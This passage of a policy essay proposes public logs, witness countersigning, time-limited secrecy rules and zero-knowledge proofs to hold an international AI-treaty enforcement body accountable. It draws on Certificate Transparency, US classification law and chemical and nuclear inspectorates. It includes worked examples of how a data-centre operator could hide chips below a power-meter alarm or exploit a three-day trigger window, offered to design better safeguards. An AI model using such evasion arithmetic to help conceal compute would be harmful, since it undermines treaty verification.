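National audit offices, universities and courts would make better witnesses than foreign ministries, because a government would find it harder to order them to sign or refuse. Goodwill may not be enough to recruit them. In *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, DeBlasio (2026) wrote for Google's Chrome team that organisations have few incentives to run today's certificate logs, so Chrome plans to make certificate issuers host copies of each other's logs. A treaty could similarly oblige its members to fund witnesses. Each witness should also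 keep a full copy of the log, because a signed root is no use to readers if the body withholds the entries it covers. The log would have so few entries that storing it would cost almost nothing.

A public blockchain could help prevent the log from being quietly rewritten. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, wrote regular summaries of an AI agent's log to one for $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. States negotiating a treaty can agree on witnesses beforehand, so a blockchain looks more like a fallback if they cannot agree.

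### Certificate Transparency, the working example

A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue these certificates, and a mistake by any one of them can endanger users everywhere.

In July 2011 an intruder already inside the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, reached its certificate servers and began issuing false certificates. That August, about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran, checked the validity of a false Google certificate. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar kept most of its log files on those same servers, and somebody had tampered with them. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, DigiNotar did not know what it had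 issued because parts of the logs were gone. Nobody outside DigiNotar had a record that could fill the gaps.

The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities submit certificates to public logs run by several organisations. In January 2015, Chrome began requiring this for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. On 14 September that year, Thawte, a brand of the authority Symantec, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs and reported it on 18 September (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec investigated itself and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Without the logs, outsiders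 would have had little way to tell that Symantec's account was incomplete.

The logs have often failed, mostly in mundane ways. Under the 2013 design, a log could accept a certificate at once and promise to add it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Several important logs broke that promise, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Running the old logs also cost Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, close to seven figures a year in cloud fees. In July 2025 Chrome retired a DigiCert log after unrecoverable errors. Certificates already in use stayed valid if they also had a timestamp from a log still in service, according to *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025). In January 2026 an operator switched off a log that Chrome still listed as usable, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Sunsetting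 Tuscolo2025h2*.

Chrome's engineers now watch the logs almost continuously. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), they require logs to be available 99 per cent of the time and to miss no deadlines, and they aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. DigiCert announced that from June 2026 it would extend logging to every public website certificate, including test certificates, because of Google's rules for certificate authorities that Chrome trusts.

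The next version, described in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), uses certificates that are themselves proofs of inclusion in a public log, so an authority cannot issue one without logging it. Chrome is testing them on real traffic and plans to start introducing public ones in early 2027. DeBlasio explained that Chrome will require signatures from the issuer and from at least one separate organisation that holds a copy of the log. The signatures will use ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An enforcement body's log would need similar protection, since its entries might serve as evidence decades later.

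### Who can be blamed for what

A log can reveal that something went wrong without showing who did it. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, analysed this problem with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. They assumed perfect cryptography and required the evidence to identify everyone whose cheating caused a false certificate to be accepted, without implicating anyone innocent.

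Ordinary Certificate Transparency meets this standard for certificate authorities only if the log operators are honest and an honest monitor is checking the logs for false certificates. A dishonest operator can hide a false certificate from the monitor, and then nobody learns that anyone is to blame.

Chrome has an optional feature in which some users' browsers send a random sample of the certificates they encounter to a monitor run by Google. Treitz and Künnemann prove that, for every certificate checked this way, an honest monitor can correctly blame the authority, the log or both. In an older proposal, browsers would share only the logs' signed summaries. Sharing summaries can expose a log that shows different versions to different readers, but it cannot establish whether the authority did anything wrong, because the summaries do not contain the certificate that the authority signed.

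When the enforcement body issues an order to a company, the company should receive and keep the complete signed order as well as the proof that it was logged. If the order later disappears from the log, the company can show both that the body issued it and that the log has changed. With only an old summary of the log, the company could show that the log had changed but not that the body had issued the order.

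A hidden order may also be easier to detect than a false certificate. The monitor in the analysis has to know which certificates a website's owner approved, whereas a company knows whether it has received an order. Even companies that were afraid to report would help. If 20 companies received unlogged orders and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of reporting its order, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. In practice their fears might not be independent, since one threat could silence them all.

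### What "real time" should mean

A treaty should define "real time" as a deadline, the longest time that may pass between a decision and its entry in the log. In the invented case, an official decided on the pause order at 10:00 on day 11, and it took effect at 18:00. With a 15-minute deadline, the entry would be public by 10:15, and anyone who knew about the building's cooling system would have nearly eight hours to object before the order took effect. With a 24-hour deadline, the entry could appear as late as 10:00 on day 12, after the chips had been off for 16 hours.

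A long deadline also makes it easier to leave entries out of the log. If a company gave in to a questionable demand within a day, officials might be tempted never to record it.

The technology no longer requires a day's delay. Aas explains that newer certificate logs hold each submission for a moment and reply only after adding it, so operators no longer promise a later addition that they might fail to make. An enforcement body would spend most of the time filling in the entry's fields, and officials ought to have that information ready before they decide. An immediate public entry could warn the target of a surprise inspection, but the body can avoid this by making the entry on time and sealing some of its content temporarily.

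A harder problem is that a log can show when an entry arrived but not when an official made the decision. An official who decides on Monday and writes "Wednesday" in the form can meet any deadline that runs from the decision. Outsiders can check only the time an order reaches its addressee, so the treaty should require officials to log the order before delivering it.

### Orders that bind only if logged

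Browsers are an example of how to enforce that requirement. The 2013 standard requires them to reject any certificate that comes without a log's signed timestamp. An authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but compliant browsers will refuse it.

A treaty could apply the same rule to orders. An order would bind a company only if it arrived with an inclusion proof and a summary countersigned by enough witnesses. The company's computer could check these in a fraction of a second. If the proof was missing, the company could keep training without violating the treaty, and no member state could punish it for doing so.

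The logging rule is stronger than an ordinary duty to report because an official who wants the chips switched off has to create the public record first. With only a duty to report, the official could act and hope nobody notices the missing report. The rule could cover anything that needs someone else's cooperation. A data centre's guards could check for proof of logging before admitting inspectors, and banks in member states could do the same before freezing an account. A developer claiming an exemption from the training limits would have to show that the exemption was in the log.

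The treaty should require proof of inclusion in the log. Treitz and Künnemann found that none of the major browsers they examined check inclusion themselves when accepting a certificate, because of privacy and efficiency concerns. The browsers instead accept signed promises of inclusion from at least two logs, which a dishonest operator can break. The download tool for the Go programming language verifies an inclusion proof for every software module, according to Valsorda. An enforcement body would issue so few orders that it could easily meet this stricter standard.

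A browser can reject an unlogged certificate automatically, but a developer that needs the body's approval for its next training run might obey an unlogged order given by telephone, whatever the treaty said about its legal force. One remedy is to let companies record requests that the body failed to log, just as anyone can submit a certificate to a certificate log, although some companies would still keep quiet.

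The rule also makes the log a bottleneck. Certificate authorities already face this problem. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* observes that they cannot issue certificates if they cannot get enough log signatures. A state that expected a pause order could attack the log to prevent it. A second log in another country would reduce this danger. The treaty could also let an emergency order bind without proof for, say, six hours and then lapse, with no second emergency order allowed in the same case.

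None of this restrains cyber sabotage, secret surveillance or air strikes. They need no cooperation from the people who run a data centre, so those people have no chance to ask for proof. The treaty could declare that an unlogged recommendation of force has no legal effect, which would stop a state from citing one as its justification. But MIRI's draft lets states take Protective Actions without any recommendation. A logging requirement would therefore strongly limit the body's routine powers but hardly limit the most dangerous measures.

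### Truth, completeness and readers

The log guarantees only that, once the witnesses have countersigned an entry, the body cannot alter, remove or reorder it without leaving evidence that a reader can find. This assumes that the hash and signature methods hold and that fewer than 2k − N witnesses cheat. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their own log against edits, deletions, reorderings and conflicting versions. In their simulated workloads, it detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

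The log would preserve false entries just as it preserves true ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that their system cannot guarantee the truth of new entries once an attacker controls the machine, and in an enforcement body that attacker might be the Director-General.

A log that cannot be quietly rewritten can still be incomplete. The rule about unlogged orders helps when the recipient of an order wants proof, but an alarm that officials dismiss has no recipient to ask for it. The meters could write each alarm straight to the log with a consecutive number, so that officials could not choose whether to record it, but officials could still disconnect a meter.

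Even a true and complete log cannot expose wrongdoing unless someone reads it. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often verify that a log works correctly but forget to check its entries for wrongdoing. Between February 2024 and August 2025, for example, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that millions of devices use to look up websites. The service belongs to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs public certificate logs and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. All twelve certificates were in the public logs, yet Cloudflare learned of them only from outside reports in September 2025. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits that "we failed three times": its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical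 addresses, its filters were poor, and it had left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

An enforcement body's log would be far easier to follow. The invented year with 400 alarms would produce perhaps 900 entries, or two to three a day, so one person could read them all. That reader could spot an order with no end date or a group of states whose alarms officials rarely pursue.

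## Setting limits on what may be kept secret

One person could read every entry in the hypothetical year's log, but only the parts the body left visible. Some parts have to stay hidden for a while, because people who know about a surprise inspection in advance will probably clear the site before inspectors arrive. It is hard to write a rule that lets officials hide a planned inspection but not a mistaken pause order.

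### Good reasons and bad ones

Four grounds for secrecy are hard to dispute. The most obvious is that publicity can warn a suspect or show violators how to avoid detection. For a surprise inspection, this reason mostly stops applying once the inspectors arrive.

Secrecy also protects people and methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programmes among six ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, and they assume that staff would report in private. The MIRI draft allows disclosure of a whistleblower's identity "only when strictly necessary". An exposed informant might go to prison, which would deter others from reporting, and informants can face this danger for the rest of their lives.

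Companies and armed forces have secrets unrelated to any violation. Under the MIRI draft, the agency would receive some developers' training code and have supervised access to their data. Baker and colleagues treat the theft of models, data and code as the main risk to guard against. Some technical knowledge is also dangerous in itself. An inspector's report might describe how to train a powerful model with far fewer chips, and publishing it would help people evade the treaty.

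A legitimate secret and an embarrassing mistake are often in the same file. The file on the pause order would contain a sensitive floor plan of the data centre and perhaps a note that nobody had checked the cooling system. An official could mark the whole file secret and truthfully give the floor plan as the reason.

### The American rules

The United States has unusually detailed rules against this. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs how officials classify national security information. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises the system. The order was still in force on 17 August 2026, when the office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) set out procedures for appeals under it.

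Under the order, an official needs written authority to classify anything. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and must be able to "identify or describe the damage". If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, it stays unclassified. A classified document must show who classified it, why, and which portions are secret, so one sensitive paragraph need not keep a whole report secret.

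The order also forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Officials who break the rules, even through negligence, can lose their jobs or their authority to classify.

Every secret is supposed to have an end date. The official who classifies the information chooses a date or event for its release. If no earlier date is possible, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. Historically valuable records open automatically after 25 years unless an agency head claims one of nine exemptions. Only a few kinds of information, chiefly the identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction, can normally stay secret for more than 50 years.

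People with authorised access can challenge a classification, and members of the public can request a review. Appeals go to a panel of senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Advisor's staff. An agency head who loses can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. The 2026 notice tells agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents. It also confirms that requesters can go straight to the panel if an agency has ignored them for a year. But the panel may then send the request back and give the agency another year.

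### How much the American system over-classifies

Hardly anyone defends the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records that Congress passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act within ten months of the order, and the supervising office still calls overclassification a longstanding systemic problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports that there has been no government-wide count of classification decisions since 2017, because the agencies' figures were too poor to use. In that year officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify, each a fresh judgement about harm. They made about 840 times as many derivative decisions (49 million), in which people reuse or summarise information that is already secret.

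Inspectors found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they examined at five agencies, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The most common fault was a missing list of sources, so this does not mean that a third of the documents should have been public. The inspectors also reviewed nine of the guides staff use to decide what to classify and found eight deficient. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader.

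The appeals panel comes closer to measuring overclassification, because its members read the documents and decide again. In the same year it ruled on 33 documents and released 26 of them (79 per cent), 20 in full and 6 in part. But requesters choose which cases to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the millions of documents that nobody appeals. Some of the documents were also very old (one set concerned Laos in 1961), so the original decisions may have been right when officials made them.

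The delays are easier to interpret. The panel decided 14 appeals that year, closed another 44 without a ruling and had about 1,200 waiting. At that pace it would need about 21 years to clear the backlog, even if no new appeals arrived. LLRX's *Unlocking History* notes that the panel also doesn't take cases in order of arrival, so appellants have little idea when their cases will be considered.

Strong public interest does not guarantee quick release either. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wanted its records released as fully as possible, but the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists 17 interview records and a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings that were still classified. The board, which advises the President and Congress, was still pressing for their review days before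 the 25th anniversary of the attacks, according to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026).

Strict rules on one kind of secrecy can also lead officials to use another. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon proposed a power to exempt "controlled unclassified information" from those laws. A treaty should therefore limit every form of withholding, whatever officials call it.

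### How existing inspectorates handle secrets

International inspectors work under rules that favour the states they inspect, probably because those states would not otherwise let them in. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty. A later handbook, OPCW (2008), gives the state "ultimate authority" over the classification level. Publishing anything other than general information normally requires the state's consent. The annex mentions the "justified durability" of secrecy but does not specify a number of years.

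The organisation's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017), forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance. States also cannot block information that the treaty requires the organisation to pass to other members, such as annual declarations. These limits make states more transparent to each other but do little to make the inspectorate transparent. The annex provides for investigating and punishing staff who reveal too much, but not those who withhold too much, so a cautious employee will lean towards withholding. It also contains no ban on hiding the organisation's own mistakes.

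The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is similar. Its statute, in a passage quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bars staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. Under its standard safeguards agreement, inspection results go to the Board of Governors and to staff who need them. The agency cannot publish even summaries of the nuclear material it monitors unless the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. But if the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, the Board must, under the statute, tell all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

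The IAEA lifts its secrecy when a state is guilty, and the confidentiality clause in MIRI's draft works the same way. That makes sense for catching violators, but it is backwards for checking the agency, because keeping a false accusation secret protects the operator's reputation and also hides the inspectors' mistake.

The Tshwane Principles start from the public's right to know. Drafted by 22 organisations and academic centres and published in 2013, they are not binding. They allow governments to withhold defence plans, intelligence sources and information that foreign states supply in confidence. But a government must show that a restriction is lawful, necessary and protects a genuine security interest. Saving officials from embarrassment does not qualify. The principles also call for governments to disclose some information in almost all cases. After deciding to take military action,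 for instance, a government should tell the public that the action happened, its general size and scope, and the reasons for it.

### A working rule

An enforcement body could adopt the American harm test and bans, the OPCW's respect for trade secrets and the Tshwane idea of a minimum. It could also set much shorter deadlines than those for any American record. The periods below are suggestions.

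1. **Closed list of grounds.** Officials may withhold information only to avoid warning suspects or helping violators evade detection, to protect sources, to protect trade secrets or military sites, or to contain dangerous technical knowledge. A decision made to hide a violation, an error or embarrassment is void.
2. **Named decider.** One disclosure officer, who took no part in the case, makes the decision and signs it.
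3. **Written harm test.** The officer writes down who could use the information, what they could do with it and until when.
4. **Separate decision for each field.** Hiding the operator's name gives no reason to hide the date.
5. **Fixed expiry.** Secrecy ends after 30 days, or earlier if a stated event removes the reason for it.
6. **Renewal by someone else.** Only the audit board can extend it, by at most 90 days at a time and never beyond day 365. The exceptions are sources' identities and dangerous technical knowledge, which the board must reconsider every year.
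7. **Automatic release.** A custodian outside the body holds the text and publishes it on the expiry date unless the log contains a renewal.
8. **Absolute minimum.** Once an action takes effect, the body can never withhold its type, times, legal basis, evidence class, duration or route of appeal, or the office that authorised it. Before then, it may hide everything except the entry's number and time and the ground and expiry date for the secrecy.

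The existence of an entry in the public log is never secret. This rules out a common American practice under Executive Order 13526, which says an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. The body can also place a cryptographic commitment to the hidden text in the log, so that nobody can change the text without detection before its release.

Fields that are harmless on their own can be revealing in combination. If a state has only one large data centre, naming the state identifies the site. The Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts for this reason. The disclosure officer should also be able to withhold fields because of what they reveal together, but would have to withhold the fewest needed to break the connection.

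### The pause order on day 0, day 30 and day 365

Here the count starts with the pause order, which the body issued on day 11 of the training run and lifted 21 days later.

| Information | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, legal basis, duration, route of appeal, authorising office | Public | Public | Public |
| Evidence class: innocent causes not excluded | Public | Public | Public |
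| Trigger: hall power meter, version 3 | Public | Public | Public |
| Exact setting of the trigger | Hidden, to hinder evasion | Hidden if the audit board renews | Public |
| Operator and site | Hidden, to prevent commercial harm | Hidden if the operator asks and the board agrees | Public |
| Outcome | Order still in force | Public: no violation, faulty valve | Public |

Hiding the evidence class on day 0 would mainly keep everyone except the operator from seeing that the body had stopped a run without ruling out a fault in the building. An official could plausibly argue that publishing it would show a guilty operator how weak the case was. But the inspectors have already asked the operator to explain the extra power, so the operator knows roughly what evidence they have. The minimum requires the evidence class to be published, so no one has to work out the official's motive for wanting to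 hide it.

Whether to keep the operator's name secret is harder to decide. Customers and investors might abandon a company they believed was hiding chips, so a temporary seal is reasonable. The operator can waive it at any time, and a company that wanted public support against the order probably would. After the order is lifted, the suspicion is gone, but the company might still prefer not to be named in the news as a former suspect, so the audit board could give it more time. The name must be published by day 365 so that outsiders can check for bias.

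The operator's training code and workload records belong in the case file, and nothing in them would ever enter the log. The rule gives no reason to publish them when a log field stops being secret.

### Intelligence that comes with conditions

Suppose that, two days before the pause order, a rival state had told the body that the building contained hidden chips, on condition that the body reveal nothing without the state's permission. Intelligence services often share information on such terms. The Obama administration's executive order lets an agency require others to get its consent before passing on its secrets, and presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign governments' information causes damage.

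An enforcement body would struggle to refuse such terms. MIRI's draft calls the parties' own intelligence-gathering a "key source of information", and a state that feared exposure would keep its evidence to itself. Yet if the body accepts, one government can start a case against another country's company and then veto any examination of the evidence it supplied. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify than other evidence. The IAEA faced a version of this problem in Iran. In May 2008 it reported that it had received much of the information about alleged weapons studies only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies.

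The best compromise is to accept conditional intelligence as a reason to look but not as a reason to punish. It could justify a demand for records or an inspection. A pause order, a sanction or a call for force would need evidence that the body had gathered itself or was free to show to the accused. The supplying state would also have to accept three terms in advance:

- The log records at once that a state supplied intelligence, and when.
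- The audit board can read the intelligence, or the body may not use it.
- The state must answer a request for release within a fixed time, and silence counts as consent.

The last term has an American precedent. When the National Declassification Center refers an old record to an agency, the agency loses its claim to secrecy if it makes no final decision within a year.

In the invented case, the date of the tip would matter a great deal. The tip arrived on day 9 of the run, and the power draw had been high since day 5, so the rival state could have heard about the meter reading from a friendly official. If it had, the tip was based on the same evidence as the reading, and the inspectors might have wrongly treated the two as independent signs of hidden chips. The audit board could ask the state what its tip was based on.

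These terms would deprive the body of some information. A state with a well-placed agent might withhold a warning because it did not want even the audit board to see it. If the warning concerned a secret project close to superintelligence, missing it could be far worse than a mistaken pause. The rule could allow one emergency order based on undisclosed intelligence. Like the unlogged emergency order described earlier, it would lapse after six hours, and inspectors would use that time to look for their own evidence.

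### Whether to publish thresholds

Legal limits, such as a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, have to be public because companies cannot obey limits they don't know. MIRI's draft treaty states its limits in the text. If the Director-General changes a limit in an emergency, the new limit should not bind anyone until it appears in the public log.

Trigger settings are different from legal limits, because a company does not break the law by drawing more than 0.9 megawatts. It can comply without knowing the setting, so fair notice is a weaker argument for publishing it. But if the body punishes a company merely for setting off the trigger, the trigger has become a legal limit and must be public too.

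Publishing the alarm setting would help evaders. The hall in the invented case normally draws 0.7 megawatts. An operator who knew the alarm was set at 0.9 megawatts could add 0.2 megawatts of hidden equipment, enough for about 144 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 200 days without triggering the alarm.

Yet publishing the setting would also expose a much larger flaw. The trigger fires only after three days above the threshold, so an operator could run any number of hidden chips for just under three days, switch them off briefly and start again. An outside engineer would probably notice this within minutes of reading the rule. If the setting is secret, the people most likely to know about the flaw are the body's staff and anyone they have told. The same engineer might also point out that back-up cooling can add a quarter of a megawatt,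 which the body would have benefited from knowing before the pause order.

Secret settings also become easier to guess over time. Each company that sets off an alarm knows its own power draw, so it learns something about where the threshold lies. Companies can share what they learn, and a state with many data centres can experiment.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which is the basis for the US voluntary framework, provides for a classified benchmarking process to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train a model on published ones. The case for hiding the pass mark is weaker, because a developer that doesn't know what score brings restrictions can't prepare for them or tell whether the government holds its rivals to the same standard.

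A body could get most of the benefits of both approaches by publishing how each trigger works and the range of its settings, but drawing the exact threshold at random. Suppose it picks a new value between 0.8 and 0.95 megawatts each month, with every value equally likely. An operator at a steady 0.89 megawatts would have a 60 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold in any month, and only about one chance in 600 of staying under it for seven months. To be safe, the operator would have to stay below 0.8 megawatts, which leaves room for about 72 hidden chips and stretches the run to more than 13 months. The drawback is that lower thresholds would catch more faulty valves.

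The body could publish each month's value after the month ends, well before the one-year limit. Outsiders could then check whether an alarm followed the rule, and an evader would learn only a number that no longer applied. The three-day loophole would need a separate fix, such as a limit on total energy over a month.

### "As soon as security permits"

MIRI's draft lets a state delay its public statement about a Protective Action, such as an air strike or cyberattack, until security permits. This is much less specific than the working rule. "Security" could mean the safety of pilots, the secrecy of an informant or the political security of a minister. The draft sets no deadline, names no one to decide and requires no written account of the harm, so a state could never publish and still claim that security does not yet permit it. The delay also covers the whole statement, so a state could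 withhold the action's purpose and stopping conditions because one target is sensitive.

The drafters had a real problem to solve, because a state cannot announce an air strike while its aircraft are on their way. A better clause would tie the delay to that problem:

> The acting state shall publish the fact, purpose, general targets and stopping conditions of the action within 24 hours of its first physical effect. It may withhold a specific detail for up to 30 days on a listed ground, and only the audit board may extend that period.

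This would work reasonably well for an air strike, which everyone would hear about anyway. Covert sabotage is much harder. A state that had corrupted a rival's training run might want the rival to blame its own engineers for months, and a public statement after 24 hours would end the operation. Drafters could allow a longer delay for cyber operations, perhaps 30 days for the whole statement, provided the state told the audit board at the start. Some states would probably ignore even that deadline, but missing it would be a clear breach, whereas the current wording makes it very difficult to show that a state has broken the rule.

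### When the classifier also judges the harm

All these rules depend on someone predicting what would happen if the information came out. The person best placed to predict this usually works for the organisation that wants the secrecy. An intelligence officer, for example, may be the only one who knows whether a date would identify an informant. An outsider who disagrees is guessing, and will be reluctant to risk the informant's life.

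Bans on secrecy for bad motives do not solve this, because an official can sincerely believe that a document would help evaders and also be relieved that nobody will read about the cooling system. Under the American order, the head of the agency makes the final decision on whether the public interest outweighs the harm, and the provision creates no rights that a court could enforce. Even the appeals panel consists of government officials, and the President can overrule it.

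Whoever controls secrets can also reveal them selectively. In July 2026 President Trump said that Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official cited in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that careless use of that power could expose cyber tools, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. A Director-General with similar freedom could publish the evidence against one state and withhold the evidence that cleared it. Early releases should therefore require a signed reason and a log entry, as withholding does.

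Moving renewals to the audit board helps only if its members have the clearance to read everything and the expertise to question what officials tell them. The board could also track how often officials' warnings prove right, because each written harm test contains a prediction and automatic release lets the board check many of them. If a disclosure officer warned 40 times that publication would help evaders, and the board could find no such effect after any of the 40 releases, it should give that officer's next warning less weight. The Obama administration's order already requires agencies to remove classification authority from anyone who shows "a pattern of error". But the board cannot check predictions this way for secrets it keeps renewing, such as the names of informants, so the body's own judgement of the harm would remain very hard to challenge in those cases.

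## Checking secret actions without revealing them

Outsiders can use cryptography to check that nobody alters a secret document before its release and sometimes to confirm, while it is still secret, that the action it records followed a rule. Researchers at MIT have tested these methods on a similar problem, the secret surveillance orders of American courts.

### How a sealed entry works

A sealed entry is a log entry whose existence is public but whose content is partly or fully withheld for a time. It relies on a commitment, a short value that fixes the content of a document without revealing it. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, compare a commitment to a locked box. The recipient holds the box, so the sender cannot change the contents, but the recipient cannot read them until the sender hands over the key.

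One hidden field of the invented pause order is the power meter's exact alarm setting. On day 11 the body takes the text "0.90 megawatts", adds a long random number, hashes the two together and logs only the resulting 32 bytes. When the secrecy ends, the body publishes the text and the random number, and anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the log. If an official claimed that the setting had been 0.80 megawatts, the hash of that text and the random number would not match the logged one.

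The random number is necessary because the text is easy to guess. Suppose everyone knows that the setting is one of 16 values, from 0.80 to 0.95 megawatts in steps of 0.01. Without the random number, an evader could hash all 16 in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try. An operator's name needs the same protection because few companies have large data centres.

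Each field needs its own commitment and a new random number. If the body used one commitment for the whole entry, it would have to reveal the operator's name and the alarm setting together, though the reasons for hiding them may end on different dates. If two fields shared a random number, opening one would let readers check guesses about the other.

Anthropic (2026) runs a public ledger on this principle for software flaws that its models find. On 2 November it held 7,349 commitments, each shown at first only as a hash and a date. The ledger adds a severity rating once the software's maintainers have the report, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, readers can then download the original file and check its hash against the published one. If the outside security firm has since changed its rating, the page shows the new rating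 beside the sealed one.

Two features of the ledger would be unsafe in an enforcement body. First, the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so it does not prove when the document existed. An enforcement body should instead use the time when witnesses countersigned the log. Second, Anthropic can withdraw a commitment before revealing the finding, although the hash and date stay visible. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings and a larger number that were withdrawn or duplicates. A company can have innocent reasons to withdraw a report of a software flaw, but an enforcement body could use the same option to keep a mistaken order secret.

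### Proving that a hidden document follows a rule

Readers cannot tell from a commitment whether a sealed order was lawful. A zero-knowledge proof can partly solve this problem by showing them that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else.

One method that Bamberger and colleagues describe uses a colouring puzzle. Software turns the rule into a network of dots joined by lines, and turns the hidden document into a way of colouring the dots with three colours. If the document follows the rule, no line joins two dots of the same colour. If it breaks the rule, at least one line does. The proof then proceeds in rounds:

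1. The body randomly swaps the three colours and publishes a commitment to the colour of every dot.
2. The checker picks one line.
3. The body opens the commitments for the two dots at its ends, and the checker confirms that the colours differ.

The body swaps the colours again before each round, so the checker only ever sees two random, different colours and learns nothing about the document. In a network with 100 lines, a cheating body has at most a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection in each round, so its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds undetected is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

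This method is slow, and it convinces only the person who picks the lines. Newer systems produce one short proof that the body can post for anyone to check. Many need shared starting values made from random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Several institutions can generate the values together, which is safe if at least one is honest and destroys its share of the random numbers. Under a treaty, the United States and China could each contribute a share, so neither would have to trust the other.

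### The test on surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes an accountability system for the court orders that let American investigators demand a user's data from a technology company. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to lift the seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Investigators can also cheat. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

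Under the design, everyone involved posts to a public ledger.

| Party | What it publishes |
|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date on which the seal expires |
| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request for data, and a proof that the request matches a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over, and a proof that the order covered all of it |

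Members of the public can check every proof. Before handing over any data, the company checks the judge's digital signature on the order and looks for the matching commitment on the ledger, so it should detect a forged order.

The agency's proof might show that the email address in its request is the same as the one in the judge's order, without revealing the address. But it does reveal which order the agency relied on. If that reveals too much, the agency can instead prove that its request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.

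The proofs required modest computing time and storage, even on 2018 equipment. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce. Checking one took a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second when it covered 1,000 orders. The files needed to produce all the types of proof totaled about a gigabyte.

The design also lets courts calculate national totals without showing each other their files. In a simplified version with two judges and three higher courts, everyone keeps only the last two digits of a sum. The first judge has issued 7 orders and splits that number into 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207 and so count as 7. The second has issued 5 and splits it into 30, 11 and 64. Each judge sends one number to each court, and each court adds the two numbers it receives.

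| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 52 | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| Second judge | 30 | 11 | 64 | 5 |
| Published by the court | 82 | 92 | 38 | 12 |

The published numbers give the correct total of 12 orders, but no court can find out how many each judge issued, even if two courts work together.

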